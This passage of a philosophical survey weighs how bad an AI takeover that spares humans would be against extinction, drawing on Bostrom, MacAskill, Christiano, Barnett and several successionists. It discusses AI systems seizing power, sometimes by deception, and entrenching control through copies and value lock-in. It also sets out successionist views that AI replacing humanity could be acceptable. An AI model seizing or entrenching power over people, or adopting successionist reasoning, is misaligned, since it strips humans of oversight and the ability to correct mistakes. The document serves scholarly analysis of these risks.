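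Bostrom also considers delaying a launch to make it safer. When the initial risk is low, launching at once is usually best in his models. When the risk is higher, the best delay is typically under ten years. The best delay is longest when safety research advances at a moderate pace, because very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. If researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, the best plan is often to build it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it.

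One simplification in Bostrom's model makes a short delay look deadlier than it would be. To represent 40 remaining years of life, the model gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before launch. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 per cent of eight billion people. The actual rate is lower because most deaths among people now alive are decades away. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. At the model's death rate, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by about 2 percentage points. At the actual rate, about 0.6 points is enough. So even someone who cares only about people now alive has reason to favour somewhat longer pauses than Bostrom's figures suggest.

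In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom told another critic in the paper's online discussion that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it is worth examining separately because it may be one component of a more plausible view.

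In Bostrom's models, a catastrophe kills everyone. If some takeovers spared people, a failed launch would harm existing people less than he assumes, and a purely person-affecting calculation would favour taking even more risk. In the extreme case, an AI would seize power and then cure ageing, giving people 1,400 years to live instead of 40, and the takeover would count as a success. Anyone who finds this unacceptable probably thinks something matters besides the length and quality of existing people's lives.

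### Whether humanity would continue

Billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct. Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that this is partly why many people think extinction is bad for reasons beyond the deaths. When people die in the ordinary course of events, others survive them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls theories that count a loss beyond the deaths "further-loss views". On the rival "equivalence views", extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, so sparing everyone's lives would avoid nearly all the harm they count. On a further-loss view, it also matters what else extinction would destroy, and whether a powerless humanity would still have it.

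For Johann Frick, the further loss is humanity itself, which he believes has value for its own sake. His reasons, quoted by Finneron-Burns in *'Humanity'*, include people's capacity for language and rational thought, their sensitivity to moral reasons, their art and science, and their sense of history. Comfortable people under AI rule could keep all of these, although AI systems would probably do most of the important science. But Frick wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", and someone who thinks a people must direct its own affairs to flourish might deny that humanity would be flourishing under AI rule.

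Frick also imagines a human species in which each generation knows nothing about the ones before it. He thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would then be gone. An AI that raised children in ignorance of human history would therefore preserve the species while destroying a large part of what he values.

Frick's view and the person-affecting view differ on the case of the few thousand people in a sealed habitat. Frick argues that valuing humanity for its own sake doesn't commit anyone to wanting more people. If the few thousand flourished and kept their history and culture, they could preserve most of what he cares about, even though almost everyone now alive had died. So his argument gives a strong reason to avoid extinction, but a much weaker one to prefer a takeover that spares billions to one that spares thousands. Most of the moral difference between those two takeovers has to come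 from the deaths themselves.

Finneron-Burns defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", and she thinks it can end while members of the species live on. This could happen if people became so dependent on technology that they lost their intelligence, or if everyone lived a wretched life under a repressive world government. Humanity would also end if uploaded minds or AI systems replaced humans, even if they could do everything that humans do. Her definition therefore excludes people whose scanned brains run as software, although this is one of the ways an AI could preserve people using the fewest resources. It includes a population under light supervision as long as people keep learning, making things and living well. But if AI systems did all the difficult thinking, people might gradually lose their intelligence, as in her first example.

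In *The Afterlife* (2012), Samuel Scheffler considers what living people need from those who come after them. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that few people would be indifferent, even though they would not live to see the destruction. He argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. Many projects would also seem less worthwhile. Cancer research is an obvious example, because a cure may be a long way off and most of its value lies in helping many people over a long time.

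The asteroid would kill the reader's family and friends, which could explain much of the dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but people can no longer have children. He expects widespread apathy and despair in such a world. A review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews draws out the implication that what matters to people depends more on their confidence that others will outlive them than on any belief in their own afterlife.

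People under AI rule would still have children to raise, pupils to teach and audiences for their songs. They could hand down a language, a religion or a recipe, provided the AI systems allowed it. They would have much less reason to campaign for better laws or design institutions, because humans would no longer decide such things. Human scientists might also find cancer research pointless, but only because the AI systems were better at it, and patients would still benefit. Much of what Scheffler thinks people depend on would therefore survive their loss of power.

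Scheffler's argument does less to show how bad a sudden extinction would be, because if an AI killed everyone in a day, nobody would live through the despair he describes. He also concedes that conjectures about how people would react to such remote situations may well be unreliable, and other philosophers have suggested that people could find enough worthwhile projects even without future generations.

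### People born without power

A strict person-affecting view offers a reply to the objection that counting only the people alive now neglects everyone born after a takeover. Those people and their descendants might never have any influence over the world. But a takeover would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed if humans had kept control. On this view, the takeover would not have made these people worse off, provided their lives were worth living, so their powerlessness would not count against it.

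That is hard to believe. Children born into slavery have a complaint of their own, even if they would never have been born had their parents been free. A defender of the person-affecting view can accept this by distinguishing the question of which outcome is better from the question of how people may treat one another. Once later generations exist, they have claims against whoever holds power over them, and AI systems that refused to share power would wrong each new generation. This is a strong reason to prefer human rule to AI rule, but not to prefer extinction, since those generations would then never exist.

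The earlier figures give an estimate of the neglected loss. If eight billion people are always alive and each year of life is worth a fifth less without self-government, AI rule causes a loss equivalent to 1.6 billion years of life every year. After 200 years, the total reaches 320 billion years, as much as extinction would take from everyone alive today. But extinction would also prevent later generations from living, a loss of eight billion years of life every year. If both losses count, extinction remains five times as bad as AI rule, however far into the future the calculation goes.

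Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that nothing in the moral theories of Frick and Finneron-Burns rules out a claim to be born. This challenges one reason for counting the loss of power but not the lives that extinction would prevent, which is that nobody has such a claim. Counting only the loss of power also has a strange result. After enough time, extinction would seem better than a long line of people who were glad to be alive, merely because they could have had even better lives.

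The five-to-one ratio is much less secure than this reply to the objection. The ratio depends on the assumption that humans in control of their future would only keep eight billion people living roughly as they do now. If they would instead have settled other planets, or learned to live far better lives than anyone does today, AI rule could deprive later generations of much more than a fifth of what they might have had.

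## The case that losing control of the future is nearly as bad as extinction

On the impartial long-term view, an AI takeover could destroy most of the value at stake even if nobody died, because humans would lose the chance to reach the best futures. Killing everyone as well would then destroy comparatively little more. The argument builds on Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars.

### Parfit's comparison without recovery

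With today's population, a war that killed 99 per cent of people would leave about 80 million alive. Killing them too would raise the death toll by only about one per cent, but Parfit thought this would be very much worse than the 7.9 billion deaths before it. Most people surveyed in Schubert's *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism* (2018) disagreed. Schubert attributes the disagreement to what people value most. Those who focus on individual deaths will think the first 7.9 billion deaths far worse, while those who focus on the lost future will agree with Parfit, because the 80 million could rebuild and only their deaths would rule that out.

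Parfit was thinking especially about progress in ethics. As Coghlan explains in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, Parfit believed that religious assumptions had held moral philosophy back and that it might advance enormously over the coming millennia. Coghlan finds this too narrow and adds science, art, law and medicine. He also adds people's capacity to care morally for one another, and thinks its loss would make extinction terrible even if nobody ever made another discovery. Powerless survivors would keep that capacity and could go on studying ethics, but their conclusions would no longer affect how the world was run.

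Suppose the two wars were AI takeovers instead. One leaves 80 million people alive but permanently without power, and the other kills everyone. The 80 million can no longer rebuild a civilisation that directs itself, so they have lost much of what made their survival so important to Parfit. A takeover that kills nobody does the same damage to humanity's prospects.

Parfit's reason applies only partly, however, because AI systems that left people the Earth could also leave them its remaining billion habitable years. A takeover with survivors would be nearly as bad as extinction only if most of what humans could achieve goes beyond a comfortable life on one planet. Achieving it might require the resources of space, or ways of living that the AI systems would not allow.

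### A model of the lost resources

A simple model makes the argument about space explicit. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Let *s* be the share of all reachable resources under human direction, *h* the value that humans would produce with each unit of resources, and *a* the value that AI systems would produce with each unit. Then

total value = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *a*.

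Suppose *h* is 1, so that a future entirely under human direction is worth 1, and *a* is 0.1. Suppose also that humans keep one billionth of the resources after a takeover.

| Outcome | Human share | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Humans direct everything | 1 | 1 |
| Humans survive a takeover | One billionth | 0.1000000009 |
| AI systems take over and everyone dies | 0 | 0.1 |

Losing control costs about 0.9. Human survival after that adds 0.0000000009, which is less than a billionth.

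A billionth of the galaxies within our reach would still be a vast territory. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that our civilisation could ever affect 20 billion galaxies, and a billionth of that is 20 galaxies. If people kept only the solar system, they would have one star out of about 10^22, and the survivors' contribution would be even smaller.

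Losing control reduces the value of the future by (1 − *s*)(*h* − *a*), while the survivors' share adds *s*(*h* − *a*). The loss is therefore (1 − *s*)/*s* times the gain, whatever the values of *h* and *a*, as long as they differ. This ratio is about a billion to one if humans keep a billionth of the resources, nine to one if they keep a tenth, and one to one if they keep half. The argument does require *h* to be larger than *a*. If AI systems would use resources better than humans, which depends partly on whether they have experiences and what they want, the loss of control becomes a gain.

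The model compares a takeover that spares people with one that kills them. An extinction that leaves no AI systems behind, such as one caused by an asteroid impact, would be worth 0, so by these numbers even the deadliest takeover would be better. But another civilisation might eventually replace ours. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if humans died out and most other mammals did not, there is a better than even chance that another species would rebuild civilisation while the Earth was still habitable. If none did, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. That leaves roughly a 25 per cent chance that neither happens.

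If these replacements were as good on average as a human civilisation, the loss from an asteroid would be only about 0.25, against 0.9 for a takeover, because after a takeover the AI systems would already have claimed the space. MacAskill suspects that most readers would expect the replacements to be worse than humans, and guesses about evolution over hundreds of millions of years deserve little weight. Still, the claim that losing control is nearly as bad as extinction is strongest when AI systems take over in both cases.

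The model also leaves out much of what people care about. It gives no weight to rights and no special importance to people now alive, so the murder of eight billion people counts only as the loss of the resources they would have used. In the model, ten galaxies are worth exactly ten times as much as one, and the Earth is worth no more than any other matter. Including rights and present people would not make losing control any less bad, but it would make a takeover that killed everyone much worse than one that didn't.

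Some philosophers would object most to the model's treatment of the Earth. Mogensen cites G. A. Cohen and Frick for the idea that people should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. Someone may refuse to trade an old family house for two better ones. A person who felt this way about humanity or the Earth could accept every number in the model and still care more about what happened on this planet than about all the galaxies together.

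### Why permanence matters

The numbers above assume that humans would never regain control. Suppose instead that the survivors had a 1 per cent chance of taking everything back. The expected value of the takeover would be

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109,

which is 0.009 more than if everyone had died. That is ten million times as much as the survivors' billionth was worth. So even a faint hope of recovery would be a far better reason to want survivors than anything they could do with their own resources. But about 0.89 would still be lost, and a takeover with survivors would still be 99 per cent as bad as one without them. Only a substantial chance of recovery would separate the outcomes much. At 50 per cent, the takeover would be worth 0.55, halfway between extinction and full human control.

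The Forethought essay argues that the past fall of empires and decline of ideologies is weak evidence that recovery is likely, because a process can be unpredictable for a while and then settle, as a roulette ball does. Rulers have lost control because they died, because they could not choose their successors' values, and because rivals or new inventions upset their plans. Advanced AI could remove each of these causes. A regime could give an AI a constitution to enforce, keep copies of the system in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Whoever controlled the design of new minds could make them loyal from the start.

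A regime could start without some of these tools. If it were secure for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He presents such lasting effects as reasonably likely within our lifetimes, a much weaker claim than the model's assumption that they are nearly certain. The reasoning seems strongest for a single AI system in firm control. Many competing systems might disrupt one another's plans for a long time, although humans would not necessarily benefit.

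Permanence also matters because people make moral mistakes that they recognise only later. For most of history, people lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that these practices often weren't obviously wrong to people at the time, even to the victims. Nobody today can list all the practices that later generations will want to end. Ord worries that humanity can now make mistakes it could never recover from, but still lacks the maturity and foresight to avoid them.

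Over long periods, the ability to correct moral mistakes makes a large difference to how well a civilisation does. Suppose two civilisations each have a 1 per cent chance per century of making a serious moral mistake. If the first can notice and undo each mistake within a century, about 99 per cent of its centuries will go well. If the second can't undo its mistakes, the chance that it has avoided one falls to 37 per cent after 10,000 years and below 1 per cent after 50,000.

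An AI in power could correct some errors, such as a failed power station or a false theory of physics. But if its aims were mistaken, it would have no reason to correct them, because by its own standards nothing would have gone wrong. Humans would therefore depend on the AI having started with either the right aims or a real willingness to revise them.

People would therefore be worse off from the first day of AI rule, before the AI systems had done anything bad, because they would have lost the power to correct mistakes. Similarly, a family is worse off as soon as its fire insurance lapses, even if the house never burns down. Human rule doesn't guarantee that mistakes can be corrected either. An immortal dictator could make a society's values just as permanent as a misaligned AI could, and the argument from permanence counts equally against that outcome.

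### Futures that fall short

MacAskill is better known in this debate for claiming that futures in which humans keep control could also lose most of their possible value. *Better Futures* separates "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. He counts both extinction and permanent disempowerment as failures to survive that leave roughly nothing of value, so he assumes, rather than argues, that the two are close in value.

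In his basic illustration, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and the future if it survives would be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 20 per cent of that 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80 per cent of the missing 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of that future from 10 to just 12.5 per cent of the best would be worth as much as removing the whole risk of catastrophe.

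MacAskill and Moorhouse defend something like the 10 per cent figure, which may seem low for a future without a catastrophe, by imagining a "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and at peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. They then look for ways such a world could still go badly wrong. It might treat huge numbers of conscious digital minds as property. It might ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Or it might be tiny compared with what was possible, and its inhabitants, being content, would have no reason to notice.

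If the value of a future is the product of several factors, one flaw can remove most of that value. Similarly, a person with an excellent job, family and income may still have a poor life because of constant pain. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six factors scored from 0 to 1, where five score between 0.87 and 0.99 and one scores 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. With five independent factors that are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected product is (1/2)^5, or about 3 per cent of the maximum.

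Applied to marginalised survival, this suggests that a world in which AI systems kept everyone fed, healthy and entertained could still have lost nearly everything. But the same reasoning also counts against human control. Setting *h* at 1 in the resource model assumed that humans would make the best possible use of whatever they had. If they would reach only 10 per cent of the best feasible future, as in MacAskill's illustration, *h* is 0.1 on his scale. AI systems a tenth as good as humans would score 0.01, and the loss from a takeover would be about 0.09 instead of 0.9. That loss would still be a billion times the value of the survivors' share, but most of what the takeover seemed to destroy would be value that humans were never likely to produce.

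MacAskill adds that a world that only narrowly avoids catastrophe is probably badly coordinated or poorly led, so its future may be worse than average. That lowers the benefit of preventing a takeover a little further.

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against dividing futures into catastrophes and successes. They accept that a misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe while conserving humans as people conserve giant pandas, but they think the value of the future could fall anywhere on a range. In their example, governments can remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming an authoritarian world government that would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable for as long as it lasted. Refusing keeps 99 per cent of the expected value and accepting keeps 95 per cent, so refusing is better on this reckoning. Even a small permanent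 loss of freedom could then be worse than a small risk of everyone dying. A takeover that left humans in charge of a third of the world's resources would also differ greatly from one that left them only a reserve.

### Doubts about astronomical stakes

Losing control of the future is a small loss if the future would not have been good. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, accepts that extinction would plausibly be bad for many people alive today, but he considers the value of the planet's continued existence an open question because there is so much suffering on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse give him some support, as they think the suffering of farmed animals may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Parfit returned to the question in 2011, in the last book he published in his lifetime. According to Mogensen, his discussion was brief and inconclusive,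 though he leaned towards thinking that our descendants might make the future very good.

A sceptic may also doubt that anyone can predict how good a distant future would be. On this view, the one clear long-term effect of extinction is to make it less likely that any civilisation will exist. An AI takeover has no such effect, because the AI systems would probably build their own. The Forethought essay concludes that such a sceptic has no long-term reason to prevent a takeover, though plenty of short-term ones. Anyone who expects an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one is already predicting how good the distant future will be.

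Uncertainty about how long civilisation will last also reduces the stakes. If civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of ending in each century, it can expect to last about 100 centuries. With a steady population of eight billion and 80-year lives, that comes to a trillion lives instead of Bostrom's 10^16. People alive today would be nearly 1 per cent of the total, so their deaths would count for much more in the comparison. Humans would also be unlikely to reach many other galaxies in 10,000 years. A population that kept the Earth would therefore keep a large part of what was at stake, and its survival would no longer look negligible.

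This kind of discounting rarely settles the matter, because the risk might fall. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that humanity becomes safe enough to last for Bostrom's billion years. That chance alone is worth an expected 10^14 lives, a hundred times as many as in the more dangerous future. Someone who denies that the long term dominates would have to think lasting safety extremely unlikely, or give less weight to small chances of enormous benefits.

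There are good reasons to reject the assumption that value rises in proportion to resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Under that assumption, the gamble is vastly better. Now suppose people could either accept comfortable lives under permanent AI rule or fight for full control, with everyone dying if they lost. By the resource model's numbers, fighting would have the higher expected value if the chance of winning were above one in a billion.

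Few people would call that a good bet. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a theory about which prospects are more valuable can be combined with a rule against taking such gambles, but they accept that it seems wrong even to value tiny chances of grand futures so highly. The example is a strong reason not to rank outcomes by the model alone, especially since the model leaves out rights and present people, which makes the bet look better than it is.

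### Whether a small share could be enough

One way to avoid these gambles is to deny that value keeps rising with resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill call one version of this position "easygoing liberalism". Its supporters mainly want people to live the lives they choose, and think abundance and freedom are roughly enough. On this view, a common-sense utopia would have most of the value of the best possible future, and it would fit inside one solar system.

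This reply can reverse the model's conclusion. Suppose, again for illustration, that human-directed resources are worth *s*/(*s* + *k*), where *k* is a ten-billionth of all reachable resources. The first small share is then extremely valuable, and further resources add less and less. Full control is still worth almost exactly 1, but a billionth of the resources is now worth 10/11, or about 0.91. If we leave aside the AI systems' own civilisation, losing control removes only about 0.09 of the value, and extinction would remove the remaining 0.91. Both versions of the model give humans the same resources and differ only in how quickly additional resources stop mattering.

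MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that value has a ceiling low enough for this. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, then anything humans do changes the total only slightly. Even a curve is nearly straight over such a small change, so twice the resources would again be worth about twice as much. To avoid this result, the ceiling would have to apply only to the difference that our own civilisation makes. They think such views have serious problems, though *Beyond Existential Risk* concedes that an upper limit is intuitive. It admits to the common-sense intuition that no future could be worth a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction if the alternative were a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

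People under AI rule might not have a common-sense utopia. They would have its food, medicine and leisure if the AI systems chose to provide them, but the systems could limit what people did and withdraw the support later. A small share is a much better substitute for control if people can rely on keeping it and use it as they like.

What the AI systems would do with everything else also matters. If good and bad things count separately and only the good has a ceiling, a wonderful human world cannot make up for a great deal of suffering elsewhere. In one model of this view, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that a civilisation spread across 10^22 stars would fall short of a mostly great future if it used even one part in 10^22 of its resources for bad things, since that would equal a whole star system of them. On such a view, a modest human share could be enough only if the AI civilisation around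 it contained almost no suffering.

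## Whether a civilisation of AI systems would itself be worth having

AI systems that took control would probably build a civilisation of their own. If they were moral patients (beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake) and led good lives, a takeover would destroy less value than one might infer from the loss of human control. Human extinction need not be the worst outcome either, because a flourishing AI civilisation without humans might be better than a miserable one in which humans survived.

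### Deserving concern and deserving to inherit the future

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI, one that isn't trying to do what humans want, would still be morally valuable. He separates whether an AI is a moral patient, for instance because it can suffer, from whether it has preferences that would be good to satisfy. People easily confuse the two. A cruel man can suffer, and it would be wrong to torture him, but that is no reason to make him king. Likewise, people could owe a conscious AI decent treatment and still have good reason not to let it control the universe.

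Christiano thinks the AI's preferences matter more for the long-term future. Many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, and he traces this feeling to a comparison with children. He thinks comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate, and that an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit isn't obviously a good thing. He also worries that developers will learn to make systems extremely good at winning sympathy. An AI with a corporation's aims might then seem more human than humans do, and anyone who doubted its worth would look like a moral monster.

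He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what humans want. If extinction is worth nothing, a future under a good successor must be worth at least 90 per cent as much as a future with aligned AI.

His guess for unaligned AI in general was far lower. He estimated that its flourishing would recover about a quarter of the value that humanity loses by failing to align it. On that estimate, a takeover would still destroy three-quarters of the value, though he said that more thought might move the share recovered to zero or above 90 per cent.

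### The argument from cooperation

Christiano's case that some unaligned AI systems would be good successors begins with the golden rule. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth wrong the people of Alpha Centauri, for much the same reasons he would object to one country wronging another. If AI proves very hard to align, humans might be in roughly the same position towards an unaligned AI as towards an alien civilisation, except that humans arrived first and can refuse to create the AI. A good cosmic citizen might prefer to step aside rather than run a large risk of extinction, or of an AI that nobody would be happy with.

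He develops the idea through a thought experiment that he admits is insane. Suppose people built AI by simulating a planet like Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, and then gave that civilisation control of the real world. Its members would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than biological humans. Ecological disasters could hardly harm them, and they would find it easier to keep up with any AI they built. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world, receive the world of the people simulating it, and avoid the 10 per cent risk of extinction.

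Selfish civilisations would accept a new world and keep their old one. To prevent this, Christiano proposes that the simulators test a civilisation first and release it only if it would do the same for others. A civilisation would also have a selfish reason to be kind, because it could not rule out that it was being tested inside such a simulation.

One reader doubted that anyone could run the test, because a civilisation at the point of decision would be running huge simulations of its own, and its simulators would not have enough computing power to copy the whole situation. They would have to predict how an alien society would behave, which might be about as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano replied that they could learn enough by simulating smaller groups facing the important choices.

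Christiano has good grounds for saying that some unaligned AI could be worth having, but his argument applies to minds with a history much like ours that have passed a test of willingness to cooperate. AI systems that companies train on text and tasks have no such history, and one that seized power by deception would have given strong evidence that it would fail the test. His argument therefore has little bearing on the AI in a typical takeover scenario. He regarded the idea as a fallback and still strongly preferred aligned AI, because that would leave humans free to think longer before making an irreversible choice.

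### Who would fill the universe with good lives

In 2024, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that total utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer a future with aligned AI to one with unaligned AI. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. Barnett reasons that AI systems will probably satisfy their preferences in both futures. Alignment changes what those preferences are, but that does not in itself change the sum.

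The argument fails if an aligned future would contain more conscious beings or happier ones. Some people expect this because they doubt that unaligned systems would be conscious. Barnett points out that octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Consciousness may therefore arise readily in sophisticated minds. A strange goal needn't prevent consciousness, since an AI might get as much satisfaction from making a paperclip as people get from owning a luxury watch.

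Others expect aligned AI to do better than unaligned AI because some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings, but Barnett thinks few do. He points out that birth rates are falling, that most of the other conscious creatures humans bring into existence are raised for food, and that most people would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. He also argues that unaligned systems trained on human writing would pick up human moral concepts and might turn out more utilitarian than humans.

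Barnett thinks it would be very bad if AI killed everyone, mainly because of the deaths, but he doesn't think it would be far worse than the same billions of people dying of old age over several decades. He calls the wish to preserve the human species for its own sake, rather than for the sake of its members, speciesist.

Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with him in the discussion of the argument, chiefly about where most of the value would come from. If most future minds exist because they produce goods for someone else, it makes little difference whether those goods go to humans or AI systems. Greenblatt instead expects most of the value to come from those who deliberately try to create it.

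Suppose, using invented numbers, that each percentage point of the universe's resources yields 1 unit of value as a by-product of ordinary consumption, and 1,000 units when someone uses it to do as much good as possible. A civilisation that spends everything on consumption produces 100 units. If a small minority instead devotes 1 per cent of the resources to doing good, the total is 99 + 1,000 = 1,099 units, over nine-tenths of it from that minority. The fact that most people aren't utilitarians would then matter much less than Barnett supposes.

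The same arithmetic would favour AI systems if they spent 2 per cent of their resources on doing good. Greenblatt thinks people who reflect a lot would become more altruistic. He also suggests that rich people might compete for status by bidding up the price of land on Earth, which would leave other galaxies free for other uses. But he concedes that his arguments don't make a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable.

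The by-products of consumption might not be good. Humans have bred billions of farmed animals to meet demand for meat, and few people would call a factory-farmed chicken's life good. AI workers might similarly spend their lives in fear or stress if this made them more productive. A civilisation's minds are more likely to live well if someone with power cares whether they do. At least some humans have shown that they care about strangers and animals, while a misaligned AI that had just taken over the world would have given little sign of such concern.

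### Successionists on human survival

Barnett's argument supports at most indifference between human and AI civilisations. Successionists go further and see AI systems as humanity's proper heirs, although they disagree about what should happen to humans.

The best-known image of AI succession comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calls future machines our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form" in a passage quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). In his 1999 book *Robot*, he expected humans to arrange a comfortable retirement before fading away. He saw human survival as welcome for a while but not required.

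The economist Robin Hanson also regards AI systems as descendants. He thinks much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general, because biological descendants would also have values that people today would find alien. In *The Age of Em*, he imagines a future in which software minds do almost all the work while humans live on their investments. Hanson welcomes human survival, but he thinks the future could have value even if humans don't remain in charge.

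Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025 for his work in AI, presents succession by AI as inevitable. He gave four reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no single authority decides how the world is run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urges people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

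Sutton has said in several places that biological humans need not survive. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says the light of human consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Asked in a Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, he answered that human DNA isn't sacred and that he thought it would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. But he also told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, and extermination would be imposed on its victims against their will.

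Sutton's four steps are at most a reason to expect AI systems to gain power. They don't show that this would be good, and he accepts that it could be bad. When he suggested that people could choose to see AI systems as their offspring, Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, looks for a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he organised on the idea in New York in September 2025, with attendees from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could spread the flame much further, he asked, why shouldn't people let it? His view doesn't require humans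 to survive, and he dismissed tying all moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes".

Some of the guests wanted humans to merge with AI. One researcher from an AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Merging with AI might not preserve much human influence. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* gives the example of chess. For about ten years, grandmasters working with computers could beat computers alone, but eventually the human no longer added anything.

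The philosopher Derek Shiller goes furthest, arguing in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that humanity should bring about its own extinction. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that have every morally relevant feature of human minds but lack cruelty, ageing and hopeless desires. He appeals to a duty to future generations. Most people think it wrong to ruin the climate for our own gain, even though the victims would owe their existence to our choice. Shiller thinks that anyone who accepts this has no good way to deny that we have a similar reason to benefit future generations greatly when we would sacrifice little. He concludes that the decent thing is to let artificial minds replace us, because human lives use resources that could support more and better artificial lives.

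Shiller doesn't want anyone to be killed or forced to do anything. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He also allows that small human communities could remain for the sake of diversity. His argument therefore doesn't justify an AI takeover, because it requires beings that people have designed to live well and a change that nobody imposes. A misaligned AI that seized power would meet neither condition.

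His case for extinction also depends on humans and artificial minds competing for the same scarce resources, which is plausible if both have to live on Earth. But if Greenblatt is right, AI systems that expanded into space could preserve the whole planet by giving up a tiny share of their resources. A civilisation in that position would have little reason to want even a gentle extinction, unless it gave no weight to what people wanted and cared about even so small a loss.

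### Fragile values and loyalty to humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks an AI civilisation would almost certainly be worthless unless its aims derived in detail from human values. He argued in the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a good future depends on many values, and that losing even one could ruin it. He compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar to the person they wanted. An AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom, for example, might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

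If Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile, Barnett's point about training on human writing gives little comfort, because sharing most human concepts wouldn't be enough. But humans don't all share the same values either. Joe Carlsmith raises this difficulty in his 2024 essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. If a small difference in values is disastrous once someone has enormous power, people should also fear a future run by other humans. One can avoid that conclusion by holding that value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks, but then some unaligned AI civilisations might be reasonably good too.

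Carlsmith wants people to be gentle towards AI systems without assuming that the systems will be gentle in return. He recalls Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and lived among them for many summers until one killed and ate him. Carlsmith also resists Hanson's suggestion that fear of AI is prejudice against beings who are different. People may reasonably object to an AI that kills them or takes what is theirs, however similar its values are to their own. Norms of tolerance and respect for boundaries should also restrain humans, who could do great wrong by trying to control the entire future.

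In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that the idea of succession, true or not, spreads because it relieves tensions in how people think about AI. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Human obsolescence is sad to contemplate, but most people have learned to expect progress to improve life. The ideology relieves these tensions by making AI developers heroes on the right side of history.

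This is a reason to be suspicious of how comforting successionism is, but it can't show that the view is false. Shiller explains his opponents' view in a similar way, saying they are attached to their own existence and biased towards their own species. Both explanations are probably true of some people, so they largely cancel out as evidence against either view.

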